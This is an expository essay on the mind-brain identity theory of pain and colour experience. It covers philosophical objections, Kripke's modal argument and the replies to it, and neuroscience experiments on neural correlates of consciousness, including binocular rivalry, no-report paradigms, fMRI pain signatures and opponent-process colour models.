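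These replies defeat the argument about colour as it stands, but the experience of a green patch still differs from the experience of a red one, and this difference belongs to the experiences. Allan, who accepts the reply about colour, imagines everybody waking up to find that yellow things look blue and red things look green, though nobody's brain has changed. If that could happen, experiences could vary while brain states stayed the same. An identity theorist has to deny that it could, so the dispute is now about whether such a change is possible.

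### Privacy

Two scientists can watch the same brain process, but only the person in pain can report the pain from having it. That person also seems unable to be wrong about it, whereas anyone can misread a scan. Smart replied that we have adopted a rule about how to talk: as long as asking people is our only way to find out what they are feeling, we normally accept what they say.

In 1962 Kurt Baier asked what would happen if a brain scientist contradicted a patient who sincerely claimed to be in pain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smart first thought such a conflict unlikely to arise, then suggested that even sincere reports are not entirely beyond correction. C. V. Borst warned against taking this too far, because researchers rely on reports to establish the correlations between experiences and brain states. However, the reports only need to be mostly right for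 this purpose. Similarly, people calibrated the first thermometers partly by things they could feel, such as melting ice, even though their sense of temperature is easy to fool.

Place thought such reports are so rarely wrong because people claim much less in making them. Someone who says "it looks to me as if there is a bent oar" has less to get wrong than someone who says "I see a bent oar," which is a claim about an oar.

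I have a way of knowing about my pain that nobody else has. That is all that remains of the objection, and Feigl's version of the identity theory already allows for it. Similarly, I can tell how far my elbow is bent with my eyes shut, while other people have to look, but we all know about the same angle.

### Being known without neuroscience

A farmer with no education knows that he is in pain but knows nothing about M. The critic concludes that the farmer's pain has a property that the activity of M lacks, namely being known to the farmer.

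In Smart's example, the professor of anatomy is also the dean. The visitor knows that the professor hiccups but not that the dean does, so by the critic's reasoning the professor isn't the dean. But he is, so the reasoning can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

The argument goes wrong because "the visitor knows that he hiccups" can mean two things. It may mean that she would agree to the sentence "the professor hiccups". The truth of the claim then depends on which title the sentence uses, so the claim doesn't give a property of the man. Or it may mean that there is a man whom she knows to hiccup. In that case she knows it of the dean too, since he is that man. The professor has no property that the dean lacks on either reading. The farmer is in the visitor's position. He wouldn't agree to "M is active", but if the identity theory is true, there is an event in his head that he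 knows to be painful, and that event is M activity.

Being professor and being dean are two properties, so someone might insist that the man hiccups as professor and not as dean. But the difference between the properties leads back to Black's objection and does not determine how many men there are.

### Kripke's argument from possibility

Smart also considered the objection that he could imagine himself turned to stone and still having aches. He answered that he could imagine lightning not being an electrical discharge, though it is one. This was a good answer to anyone who thought that imagining something makes it true. But Smart believed that the identity of pain with a brain process was contingent, so he had to admit that pain really could have existed without the brain process. Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that an identity theorist cannot admit this.

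His argument uses the notion of a rigid designator, a term that names the same thing in every possible situation in which it names anything. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid. "The inventor of bifocals" is not, because somebody else might have invented them. In the preface to the book, Kripke says that a true identity between two rigid designators is necessary. With □ for "necessarily", the reasoning is short:

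1. Everything is necessarily identical to itself, so □(a = a).
2. Suppose that a = b.
3. By Leibniz's law, b has every property that a has, including the property of being necessarily identical to a.
4. So □(a = b).

Franklin was the inventor of bifocals, but he might not have been. This is no exception to the rule that identities are necessary, because Franklin could have done something different but could not have failed to be Franklin.

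Kripke takes "pain" and the scientific name for a brain process to be rigid. His own example is C-fibre stimulation, but he says that the choice makes no difference, so M will do:

1. If burning pain is the activity of M, neither could exist without the other.
2. It seems that M could be active in somebody who felt nothing, and that somebody could have a burning pain without M.
3. If either of these is really possible, burning pain is not the activity of M.
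4. So the identity theorist has to show that the appearance of possibility is an illusion.
5. The explanation that shows this in other scientific identities doesn't work for pain.

The argument depends on its fifth line. "Heat is the motion of molecules" also seems as if it might have been false. Kripke thinks that people who find this possible are misdescribing a different possibility. There could have been creatures who got the sensation of heat from something other than molecular motion, or who felt nothing when they stood next to a fire. In neither case would heat have existed without molecular motion. We mistake these cases for ones in which it does because we pick out heat by a sensation that it might not have caused.

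The same explanation does not work for pain. It would imply that a person who imagines M without pain is really imagining M without the *sensation* of pain. But M without the sensation of pain is M without pain, and anyone who felt exactly as if he had a burning pain would have one. A person feels a fire's heat through a sensation, but there is nothing similar between a person and his pain.

Kripke also makes this point by imagining God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving, though making creatures who feel that motion as heat takes further work. To create M activity, God only has to make suitable neurons and have them fire. Making this activity hurt, rather than tickle or feel like nothing, also seems to take further work, and if it does, the pain is not the M activity.

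Kripke suspected that his argument counted heavily against materialism, but he acknowledged that the failure of the usual moves is "no proof that no moves are available".

### Whether pain could fail to feel like pain

One option is to deny that a pain has to be felt. Smart suggests in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that consciousness may be the brain's perception of its own processes. If so, a person could have a toothache, including the agitation and the awareness of a damaged tooth, without being aware of that awareness. We could then explain the appearance as we do with heat.

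The other half of the premise is that whatever feels like pain is pain. An identity theorist could treat "pain" like "gold", as the name of whatever kind of thing our actual samples belong to. Iron pyrites looks like gold but isn't, so perhaps a state without M could feel exactly like pain without being pain.

Neither move helps much, because a dualist can drop the word "pain", use "hurting" for the way a burning pain feels, and ask whether M can be active in someone who isn't hurting. A man with fool's pain would want it to stop just as much as a man with real pain, and the argument was about his hurting. Smart would need to identify the hurting with the brain's perception of its own process, and the dualist can then ask whether that perception could occur without any hurting.

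*Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* disputes the contrast between heat and pain by pointing out that "heat" can mean a subjective experience as well as a physical phenomenon. Felt warmth, like pain, can't exist without being felt. This makes the two cases alike, but felt warmth isn't the motion of molecules in a stove. If it is physical, it is a process in the brain, and Kripke's argument applies to it as well.

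### Other explanations of the appearance

Soames (*Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, 2015) thinks Kripke misdescribed how we identify heat. On Soames's view, we perceive heat directly by means of the sensation, rather than first noticing the sensation and then using "heat" for its unknown cause. He perceives his dog Lilly in the same direct way when he looks at her. Lilly is essentially an animal, meaning she could not have existed without being one. Yet Soames can conceive of her not being an animal, and he is then thinking about Lilly herself, not a robot that looks like her.

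On this account, "heat is molecular motion" seems contingent because we needed evidence to discover that it is true. Before we had that evidence, we could coherently conceive of it being false, and it is easy to mistake what we can conceive for what could have happened. The same explanation applies to "burning pain is M activity". Soames concludes that Kripke has not shown any relevant difference between the two claims.

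A dualist can reply that the two appearances respond differently to evidence. Once people understand how molecular motion melts ice and expands mercury, most stop thinking the motion could occur without heat. Nobody expects a complete description of M to have the same effect. Soames's explanation covers someone who hasn't yet found out whether the identity is true, but not obviously someone who has all the evidence and still finds it possible for one to occur without the other.

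Hill, in *Imaginability, Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*, offers an explanation that would cover this person. He develops an idea that Doggett, in *Does Nagel's Footnote Eleven Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, traces to a footnote in Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?". To imagine a pain, you put yourself into a state a little like being in pain. To imagine neurons firing, you put yourself into a state like the one you would be in if you *saw* them, perhaps on a screen. Since these are two separate ways of imagining, you can always do one without the other. You can imagine a burning pain while picturing silent neurons, and you could do this just as easily if pain and the firing of neurons were necessarily the same thing.

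Kripke's explanation of the appearance required a second situation that we mistake for the first. Hill's doesn't, so he can agree that we are directly aware of our pains. His explanation also appeals to how human imagination works, which psychologists can investigate.

One objection to Hill is that the same two exercises often give the right answer. I can imagine a pain together with the sight of unbroken skin, and there really can be pain without a wound. So using two kinds of imagination doesn't show that what we imagined is impossible. Hill can accept this. We know that pain can occur without a wound because it often does, not because we can imagine it. If we would find the separation of pain and M imaginable whether or not it was possible, our imagining it gives us no reason to believe that it is possible. This is enough to undercut line 2 of Kripke's argument, but it doesn't support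 the identity itself.

Papineau (2011) thinks the impression of a gap is just an intuitive conviction that dualism is true, and he reads Kripke differently from most people. As *The conceivability argument and the intuition of dualism* summarizes this reading, Kripke's argument shows that all of us, including physicalists, feel that physicalism is false, and he never assumed that whatever we can conceive is possible. A physicalist who thinks that M might have occurred without pain shows that part of her still takes them to be two things.

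If this is right, pain and M seem able to exist without each other because we already feel that they are distinct, so it is a mistake to use this apparent possibility as evidence for dualism. A dualist will say that we feel they are distinct because they are, while Papineau blames the antipathetic fallacy. His reason for rejecting the feeling is a separate argument about how conscious states cause behaviour, in which, according to *Is the Mystery an Illusion?*, he finds "definitive" support for physicalism.

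### Whether "pain" is rigid

People who define pain by its causal role can reject the first line of Kripke's argument. If "pain" means "the state that detects injury and makes a creature try to avoid it", then, like "the inventor of bifocals", it could have picked out something else. Soames points out that a slightly different kind of fibre might have evolved to play this role. Pain would then have been the activity of those fibres, so on this definition "human pain is M activity" would be true but contingent, as Smart supposed.

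Kripke had considered this view and called it "self-evidently absurd". It implies that the brain state that is your present headache could have existed without playing the role, and so without being a pain or any mental state at all. Franklin could have lived without inventing anything, but it is hard to believe that this very headache could have existed without being a sensation.

Soames doesn't find the absurdity evident, but he has his own doubt about defining pain by its role. He imagines beings who detect injuries by hearing pleasant music, louder for worse injuries, and who then behave much as we do when we are hurt. He isn't confident that they feel pain, so he concludes only that Kripke's arguments are inconclusive and leaves open whether Kripke was right to reject the identity.

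### One particular pain

A token identity theorist claims only that each particular pain is some particular physical event, and makes no claim about kinds. Kripke thought this view faced much the same problem. Buchanan and Grzankowski, in *The Essence of the Mental*, set the argument out as follows, with "essentially" meaning that the thing could not have existed otherwise:

1. Every particular pain essentially hurts.
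2. No particular brain state essentially hurts.
3. So no particular pain is a particular brain state.

The philosopher Tyler Burge gave a parallel argument about beliefs. A belief about grass would be a different belief if it were about something else. But the neural event that goes with it might have had different causes in the person's surroundings, and the same event might then not have been about grass. So the neural event isn't the belief.

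Fred Feldman replied in 1974 by denying the first premise. He thought that all pains necessarily hurt only in the sense that all bachelors are necessarily unmarried. Any particular bachelor could have married, and any particular pain could have failed to hurt if the laws of nature had been different. Buchanan and Grzankowski answer that the premise still seems true when we consider a single pain, such as the one now in Oscar's foot.

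Richard Boyd accepted the conclusion but denied that it harms physicalism, because brain states might constitute pains without being identical to them, as a lump of clay constitutes a statue. Buchanan and Grzankowski object that if everything is physical, the statue must be some physical thing, and they think Boyd leaves unanswered which thing it is.

Their own answer uses the philosopher Kit Fine's notion of a "qua-object", a thing taken together with one of its properties. Some particles might come together in the shape of a chair by accident. They suggest that a chair is the particles *qua* designed seat, which is essentially for sitting on even though the particles themselves aren't. Likewise, let n be a neural state and F the physical property that makes n hurt. The neural state n has F only contingently, but n-qua-F has F essentially, so n-qua-F can be the pain. They argue that it would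 be arbitrary to reject these extra objects. If an object has five independent properties, two of them essentially, there is no good reason to deny that another object in the same place has three of them essentially.

This may save the claim that every pain is a physical thing, but not the claim that this pain is that brain state, if "brain state" means n, because Buchanan and Grzankowski agree that the pain and n are two things. They also assume that some physical property is enough to make n hurt, which dualists who appeal to zombies deny.

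A type identity theorist can reply more simply by rejecting the second premise. Kripke himself holds that a particular brain state essentially belongs to its specific type, so an event of M activity could not have existed without being M activity. If M activity is burning pain, that event could not have existed without hurting. The second premise therefore presupposes that type identity is false, and its only support is the same appearance that M could be active without pain.

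| Candidate difference | Critic's verdict | Identity theorist's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The pain is in the toe and M is in the head. | "In the toe" tells us where something seems wrong, not where the experience occurs. |
| Colour | The after-image is green and nothing in the brain is. | There is no green object, and the experience of having an after-image isn't green. |
| Privacy | Only the sufferer has the pain, but anyone can observe M. | The sufferer and the observer know about one event in two ways. |
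| Known without neuroscience | The farmer knows about his pain and not about M. | This depends on the description, as with the professor and the dean. |
| Possible separation | Pain and M could exist apart, and nothing explains this away as it does for heat. | They could not, and ignorance, imagination or an intuition of dualism makes it seem that they could. |
| Hurting essentially | This pain had to hurt and this brain event didn't. | If the pain is M activity, the brain event had to hurt too. |

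## Testing whether experience and neural activity ever occur apart

Kripke asked whether burning pain and the activity of mechanism M could exist apart. Experimenters can only ask whether they ever do.

### What the claim forbids

If burning pain is M activity, nobody feels the pain while M is inactive, M is never active in someone who doesn't feel the pain, and the pain and the activity start and stop at the same time.

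Researchers can look for pain without M in patients who have lost the tissue where M is supposed to occur. They can look for M without pain by studying people who cannot feel pain, or by stimulating the brain and asking what the patient feels. Timing is harder to test. Electrodes can time brain activity to the millisecond, but a person has to notice an experience before reporting it, and by then it has already begun.

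Confounders can look like these failures. Reporting an experience takes brain activity, because the person has to attend, decide and move a finger. Researchers who mistake this activity for M will see it disappear when they stop asking for reports, and may conclude that the experience continued without M. Causes and after-effects of an experience can also mislead them. For example, if something blocks a signal on its way to the cortex, a normal cause of pain will occur without pain. Polák and Marvan say that the true correlate is what remains after researchers have removed all such confounders. This is difficult because brain activity can differ even before the experience begins. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human skull, gives the examples of arousal, attention and expectation.

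Coarse instruments also make these tests less reliable. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing many thousands of neurons. Two quite different patterns of firing can produce the same reading, so M may seem to be active in someone who lacks it. Blood oxygen also changes a few seconds after the neurons fire, so fMRI is poor at showing when neural activity occurs.

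### A different image in each eye

Researchers can keep a visual stimulus constant while the viewer's experience changes. In binocular rivalry, for example, one eye views stripes leaning left while the other views stripes leaning right, and the viewer usually sees each set in turn for a few seconds at a time. Any neural activity that stays the same while the experience alternates is therefore not the experience of seeing either set.

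Leopold and Logothetis (1996), in *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry*, trained two monkeys to press levers to indicate which stripes they saw when each eye was shown different ones. They checked in three ways that the monkeys weren't pressing at random. Sometimes they gradually replaced one eye's stripes to match the other's, so that there was a correct answer, and the monkeys gave it more than 95 per cent of the time. The time that each image stayed visible varied in the same way for monkeys as for people, and raising the contrast in one eye had the same effect on monkeys as on people.

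They then tested 101 neurons. In V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex, only 6 of 33 cells changed their firing with the monkey's report. In V4, further along the visual pathway, 26 of 68 did, although six of these fired most when the stripes that normally excited them were invisible to the monkey. *Single units and conscious vision* (Logothetis, 1998), a later review, gives the proportion of such cells in the visual areas of the temporal lobe as about 90 per cent. The monkeys in those recordings were shown a sunburst pattern in one eye and a picture, such as a face, in the other.

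So seeing the stripes is not the firing of the V1 and V2 cells that respond to them, because most of those cells keep firing when the monkey doesn't see the stripes. Experiments on people support this. After staring at tilted lines for a while, people see upright lines as leaning the other way. Logothetis describes studies in which this after-effect was just as strong when rivalry had hidden the tilted lines for part of the time, so the visual system was still processing the lines when people couldn't see them.

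The cells in the temporal lobe are better candidates for M. The tenth of them that did not follow the monkeys' reports are not counterexamples, because M could be a pattern across many cells. But the monkeys reported what they saw by pressing levers, so the activity might have come from deciding and pressing rather than from seeing.

### Removing the report

*The exclusionary approach to consciousness* describes an fMRI study in which Frässle and colleagues used a reflex instead of reports to track what people saw. They showed people stripes drifting left in one eye and right in the other. *The No-Report Paradigm* explains that the eyes slowly follow whichever movement the person sees and then jump back, so researchers can use a camera to determine which stripes she is seeing. Rivalry produced extra activity in the frontal lobes when the volunteers reported each switch, but nearly all of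 it disappeared when they only watched.

The volunteers' experience kept switching in both conditions, so the activity that disappeared was not the experience of a switch. This doesn't rule out a role for the frontal lobes. Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues (2014), in *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?*, warn that trying to exclude the consequences of an experience may also exclude relevant evidence. In *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, researchers used prefrontal activity to detect changes in what the subject was seeing, without any reports. Perhaps fMRI misses some of this activity because neighbouring cells that respond to opposite images share a voxel.

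Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, also studied the temporal lobe. They showed a face to one eye and an object, such as a taco, to the other, and put a small jumping dot on each image. A viewer usually sees only one of the images at a time, so when she has to follow a dot, she follows the one on that image. Six people did this while pressing buttons to report which image they saw, and the dot they followed matched their report on 93 per cent of trials. Two monkeys that had never learned to report what they saw then did the task without buttons.

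Of the cells that distinguished faces from objects, 57 per cent of 348 in one face area and 73 per cent of 210 in an area further forward followed what the monkey saw. So reporting can't explain most of the earlier result. A computer could identify the image the monkey was seeing from the cells' activity on 78 per cent of trials on average, compared with 95 per cent when the experimenters actually changed the picture. But it could also identify the hidden image from the same cells. M would therefore have to be one particular pattern of activity across the cells, not just activity in them, and decoding several patterns doesn't show which of them is the experience.

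Human neurons behave in much the same way. In *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025) recorded neurons in four neurosurgical patients, in a region near the back of the brain that helps people recognise shapes. In one experiment, they hid an image shown to one eye by suddenly showing a different image to the other. Of the 36 neurons that responded more strongly to one of the images, 23 changed their activity with what the patient saw. All but one of the 36 responded less strongly than when the picture itself changed.

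Vanhoyland and colleagues also flashed pictures for 16 milliseconds and then covered them with a masking pattern. When they waited longer before showing the mask, a computer could use the patients' neural activity to identify even some pictures that the patients had got wrong. The researchers think it more likely that the patients saw those pictures and misreported them than that the neural activity occurred without the experience. The patients made mistakes even with the longest delays, when healthy people scored almost perfectly.

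No-report designs remove the outward report, but *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* notes that they are not meant to remove private judgements. A volunteer who presses no button may still think "there it goes again", and the brain activity behind that thought will also come and go with the experience.

### Whether the activity lasts as long as the experience

Someone who looks at a face for a second and a half normally sees it for about that long. If the experience is a kind of brain activity, that activity must last as long. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, as part of a Cogitate Consortium project. Supporters of two rival theories and researchers who favoured neither agreed in advance which results would count against each theory.

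According to the global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. The theory predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appears and another when it disappears, but the firing need not continue in between. Supporters of integrated information theory expected activity at the back of the cortex to last as long as the experience.

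Of the study's 256 participants, 120 had fMRI scans, 102 had recordings of their brains' magnetic fields and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Participants looked for particular targets among faces, objects, letters and invented letters, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. For the timing test, the researchers focused on pictures irrelevant to the participant's current task, to reduce brain activity that came from the task rather than from seeing.

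Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. A later exploratory search found one electrode with two bursts, both earlier than predicted. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. Only eight of the 53 face-selective electrodes there did so.

By Leibniz's law, a burst that ends within half a second can't be an experience that lasts three times as long. A supporter of the workspace theory could identify the experience with both the burst and the quiet state that follows it, but would then need a way to detect the quiet state. The lack of a second burst when the picture disappeared is a separate problem, because the participants presumably noticed the change.

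The results were also a problem for the other theory. Participants could see which way each face was turned, but the electrodes at the back of the brain picked up only weak information about this, which faded after half a second. The results also didn't show the lasting synchrony between visual areas that the theory predicts, possibly because the measurement was too coarse. One of the analyses had only 12 electrodes in V1 and V2.

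Even the 25 electrodes that stayed active are hard to interpret. The researchers didn't ask people what they were experiencing from moment to moment, because that would have brought back the problem of reports. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people had been conscious of the pictures, but didn't show exactly how long. Activity at an electrode may therefore have tracked the picture rather than the experience. Twelve of the 25 electrodes did not respond selectively to any kind of picture and were mostly in early visual areas, where the rivalry recordings suggest that most cells follow the stimulus. Ferrante and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that they were trying to challenge two theories, not to find the neural correlate.

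*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the study's more important lesson is about the measurements, not the theories. Animal studies may provide better measurements. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record from single neurons more freely than in humans.

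The start of an experience is no easier to time than its end. Vanhoyland and colleagues showed patients a face in one eye and a place in the other. In two patients, a computer could use neural activity to predict the next image they would see about 1.5 seconds before they pressed a button to report it. If the experience started at the button press, the neural activity started too early to be the experience. But the new image often appears first as patches mixed with the other image, and a patient may wait until the whole face is clear before responding. Deciding and moving a finger also take time. Unless researchers can subtract these delays, they can't treat the 1.5 seconds as the time between the neural activity and the experience.

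### A brain signature for pain

To test a pain identity, researchers need to recognise the neural activity without asking anyone what hurts. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, came closer to this than earlier researchers had. They heated the forearms of 20 healthy volunteers to four levels, from harmless warmth at about 41 °C to strong pain at about 47 °C. A computer then learned how much weight to give the activity in each voxel in order to predict the volunteers' pain ratings. For a new scan, it multiplies the activity in each voxel by that voxel's weight and adds up the results:

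S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here a₁ is the activity in the first voxel, w₁ is its weight, and k is the number of voxels. In this first study, the researchers counted a total above 1.40 as pain when comparing painful heat with warmth.

The pain signature was tested on volunteers whose scans had been left out of its training. It classed at least 94 per cent of painful conditions as painful (its sensitivity) and at least 94 per cent of painless conditions as painless (its specificity). The painless conditions included warmth, waiting for pain and remembering it.

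Three more studies brought the total to 114 people. In 33 new volunteers, the signature distinguished painful heat from warmth with 93 per cent sensitivity and specificity. Another 40 people, who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up, looked at a photograph of their former partner as well as having their arms heated. The signature classed 85 per cent of the painful heat conditions as painful, but it classed 27 per cent of the photograph conditions as physical pain. In the last 21 people, the painkiller remifentanil substantially reduced the signature's response.

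In the second study, the signature predicted how much painful heat hurt even after the researchers controlled for temperature, so it tracks the experience to some extent, not just the temperature. But it also gave higher scores for strong harmless warmth than for mild warmth, which suggests that it partly measures how intense a sensation is.

The signature is at best a way of detecting M, not M itself. Different patterns of activity can add up to the same total, so a high total in someone who feels nothing would not prove that M was active.

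### Brain activity without pain, and pain without brain activity

Painful stimuli regularly activate a group of brain areas called the "pain matrix". It includes the insula, the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) and the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of each hemisphere). One could propose that pain is the activation of these areas. Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, tested this on two people who had never been able to feel pain because a mutation had disabled a sodium channel in their peripheral nerves. Their sense of touch was intact.

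The researchers pressed a tip 0.2 millimetres wide against the back of each person's hand 24 times, for one second each time, with a force equal to the weight of about 47 grams. They did the same to four people of similar age without the mutation. The two groups rated the sensation as about equally strong, at 4.6 and 4.4 out of 10. The comparison group rated the pain at 3.2 on average, while the pain-free people reported none. Yet both pain-free people had normal activity in the pain matrix.

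Both people had activation in these areas but felt no pain, so the activation occurs without pain. A group of two is too small to show that their activity was exactly the same as in people who feel pain, since a moderate difference could easily have been missed. But if the proposed identity were true, someone who feels no pain would have no such activation at all. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, a review of chronic pain research, reports that these areas also respond to other attention-grabbing stimuli, depending on how new and how expected the stimulus is.

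Wager had two replies, according to Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*. He objected that Salomons and colleagues hadn't isolated the pain-related activity in the comparison group, and said they should have increased the painful stimulus and measured how activity changed in both groups. Wager also thinks that certain *patterns* of activity in these areas are specific to pain, even if the areas are not. Similarly, an orchestra can play many pieces, but some patterns of its playing are specific to Beethoven's Fifth. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that pain is identical to activity in those areas, but pain could still be identical to a pattern of activity within them. Applying the signature to scans of pain-free people would be a better test of the pattern.

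*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* provides evidence of the opposite kind. It describes a patient with extensive damage on both sides of the brain to the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. The patient still felt pain, and sometimes reacted to it excessively. This would be hard to explain as a faulty report, because the researchers found signs of pain in facial expression, cries, withdrawal and bodily reactions such as changes in heart rate, and all of these would have to mislead in the same way.

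This counts against Polák and Marvan's suggestion that the mechanism of pain includes the front half of the insula, although some working tissue may have survived. They could also reply that the patient's brain had reorganised and now produced pain in another way. That would protect their account of healthy brains, but it would mean that one kind of experience has two mechanisms, which is incompatible with type identity unless both belong to a single neural kind.

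*The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* offers a narrower candidate, a strip of cortex just above the deep groove that separates the temporal lobe from the rest of the brain. This strip is a better candidate than the whole pain matrix because its activity seems to depend less on how much a stimulus stands out, though the same two tests would apply to it.

### Producing the activity with electricity

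Brain stimulation lets researchers choose which part of the brain to affect, whereas with injuries and mutations they have to study whichever cases occur. If they produced M in a healthy brain and the person felt nothing, M would not be the experience.

Electrical stimulation of the prefrontal cortex has caused people to see things that weren't there. *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex* cites such hallucinations as evidence that this area contributes to conscious perception. These hallucinations are hard to explain if the area only helps people report what they see, because there was no hallucination to report before the stimulation.

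However, stimulation can affect areas far from the electrode. Logothetis notes that the inferior temporal cortex, where most cells' activity follows what a monkey sees, is directly connected to the prefrontal cortex. The hallucination could therefore be activity in the temporal lobe caused by the prefrontal activity. To find out, researchers would have to stimulate one area while recording from the other, and preferably also keep the second area inactive.

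A stimulation that produces no experience would also be ambiguous, because an electric current tends to make many neurons fire at once and may never produce the pattern that M requires. The researchers would need to record the resulting activity and check that M had occurred.

### How many apparent failures to expect

Suppose that researchers look for M and burning pain on n independent occasions and find both or neither every time. How often could the two still come apart? If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no dissociation in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

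(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a dissociation, the researchers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, and after 3,000, that it is below 0.1 per cent. The identity claim requires a rate of exactly zero, which no number of trials can establish.

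The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand trials on ten volunteers provide much more evidence about those ten people than about everybody else. If M and burning pain occurred apart in one person in twenty, a random group of ten would include no such person about 60 per cent of the time, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.6. The bound also applies only to the conditions that the researchers sampled. Mass and weight, for example, are different properties, but they would vary together in any number of trials in a laboratory on Earth.

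Because instruments make mistakes, some trials would appear to show pain without M, or M without pain, even if the two always occurred together. In 1,000 such trials, half of them painful, a classifier that is 94 per cent sensitive would miss about 30 of the 500 painful trials. If it were also 94 per cent specific, it would raise a false alarm on about 30 of the 500 painless ones. The researchers would see about 60 apparent dissociations, none of them real, and chance could easily move the total anywhere between 45 and 75.

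For the signature of Wager and colleagues, 60 errors in 1,000 trials is probably optimistic. The 95 per cent interval around their figure runs from 89 to 98 per cent, or 110 to 20 errors. They also averaged several trials before classifying them, and a single trial is noisier. When they applied the threshold from their first study to the people who had been through a break-up, it distinguished painful heat from warmth with 85 per cent sensitivity and 78 per cent specificity. At those rates, 1,000 trials divided evenly between painful heat and warmth would produce 75 missed pains and 110 false alarms, or 185 errors.

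A second measurement would help if its errors were independent of the first's. Two methods with 6 per cent error rates would then both be wrong on 0.36 per cent of trials. But two fMRI measures may both be wrong for the same reason, for example because someone's brain has an unusual shape.

A mismatch on a single trial is therefore weak evidence against an identity. The result from the two pain-free people is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a few odd trials. Neither felt pain from any of the 24 stimuli, and the activity appeared in the analysis of each person's responses as a whole.

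### What a real failure would refute

A real dissociation refutes the particular identity proposed. If pain occurs without activity in the insula, then pain isn't activity in the insula. But identity theorists claim only that pain is *some* kind of brain activity, so they can fairly propose another kind. Similarly, discovering that table salt isn't potassium chloride doesn't show that it has no chemical composition.

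But someone can go on forever replacing each failed candidate with a new one chosen just to fit the latest results. Defenders of a new candidate should therefore say in advance how to recognise it and what would count against it, as the two sides in the Cogitate study did for their theories. Even then, they can blame an unwelcome result on the participant's report. *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (2025) argues that our limited access to experience makes it unusually hard to decide between theories. If a patient has M active and says that nothing hurts, M may not be pain, or the patient may have failed to notice or remember the pain. Researchers can look at other behaviour, but they learned what that behaviour indicates partly from reports.

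Some findings would count against the whole theory. Suppose that someone's entire brain went through exactly the same activity on Monday and Tuesday, but only Monday's activity came with a burning pain. Any kind of neural activity present on Monday would also be present on Tuesday, so type identity would be false whatever candidate was proposed for M. Token identity could still be true, because Monday's pain might be one particular brain event even though the matching event on Tuesday wasn't a pain. An experience that continued while the whole brain was inactive would refute token identity as well, because there would be no brain event for it to be identical to.

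Suppose two people had the same kind of burning pain, but their brains shared no kind of activity that was absent in people without that pain. This would refute type identity for burning pain, but each person's pain could still be an event in that person's brain. Nobody can yet measure brain activity in enough detail to establish that two brains share no such activity, or that one brain has done exactly the same thing twice.

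## Testing whether the neural account predicts what an experience is like

A proposed neural state M could be active whenever a burn hurts, and only then, without explaining why a burn feels different from a cramp. A harder test is whether the neural account predicts how experiences differ. If experiences are neural states, the differences between experiences are differences between neural states. Someone who knew how the neural states resemble one another should therefore be able to work out which experiences resemble one another, and perhaps predict an experience that nobody has yet reported. Colour is a good test case because people largely agree about which colours look alike and physiologists know many of the cells involved.

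### Colour as three numbers

The philosopher Paul Churchland made the best-known attempt in 2005, in a paper he reprinted as *Chimerical Colors* (Churchland, 2007). He compared two maps of colour. The painter Albert Munsell built the first from the ways colours resemble each other. It is a lopsided solid with white at the top, black at the bottom, greys up the middle and the strongest hues around the outside. The second comes from a model of the visual system that Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson published in 1957.

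The model starts with the cones, the light-sensitive cells that we use for colour vision. One kind responds best to long wavelengths, one to medium and one to short. Let L, M and S be their activity as percentages of the maximum (this M is a cone, not the mechanism for pain), and let B be the brightness of the surrounding area. The cones excite or inhibit three kinds of "opponent" cell, each of which rests at 50 per cent:

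Red–green: R = 50 + (L − M)/2

Yellow–blue: Y = 50 + (L + M)/4 − S/2

White–black: W = 50 + (L + M + S)/6 − B/2

An R value above 50 codes for red and one below 50 for green. High Y means yellow and low Y means blue, while high W means light and low W means dark. Middle grey, with every input at 50, gives (50, 50, 50). Against a grey surround, a saturated yellow (L and M at 100, S at 0) gives (50, 100, 58), and a saturated blue (L and M at 0, S at 100) gives (50, 0, 42). The model therefore makes yellow lighter than blue, as it is in Munsell's solid.

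The cones cannot produce every combination of R, Y and W. The combinations they can produce form a solid inside a cube, and once Churchland allows for the cells' activity being harder to change near its limits, this solid has nearly the same shape as Munsell's colour solid. Matching the shape is more demanding than a one-to-one pairing, because the distances have to match as well. Churchland thought the match would be very surprising unless colour experiences *are* these patterns of opponent-cell activity, though he admitted that it doesn't prove this.

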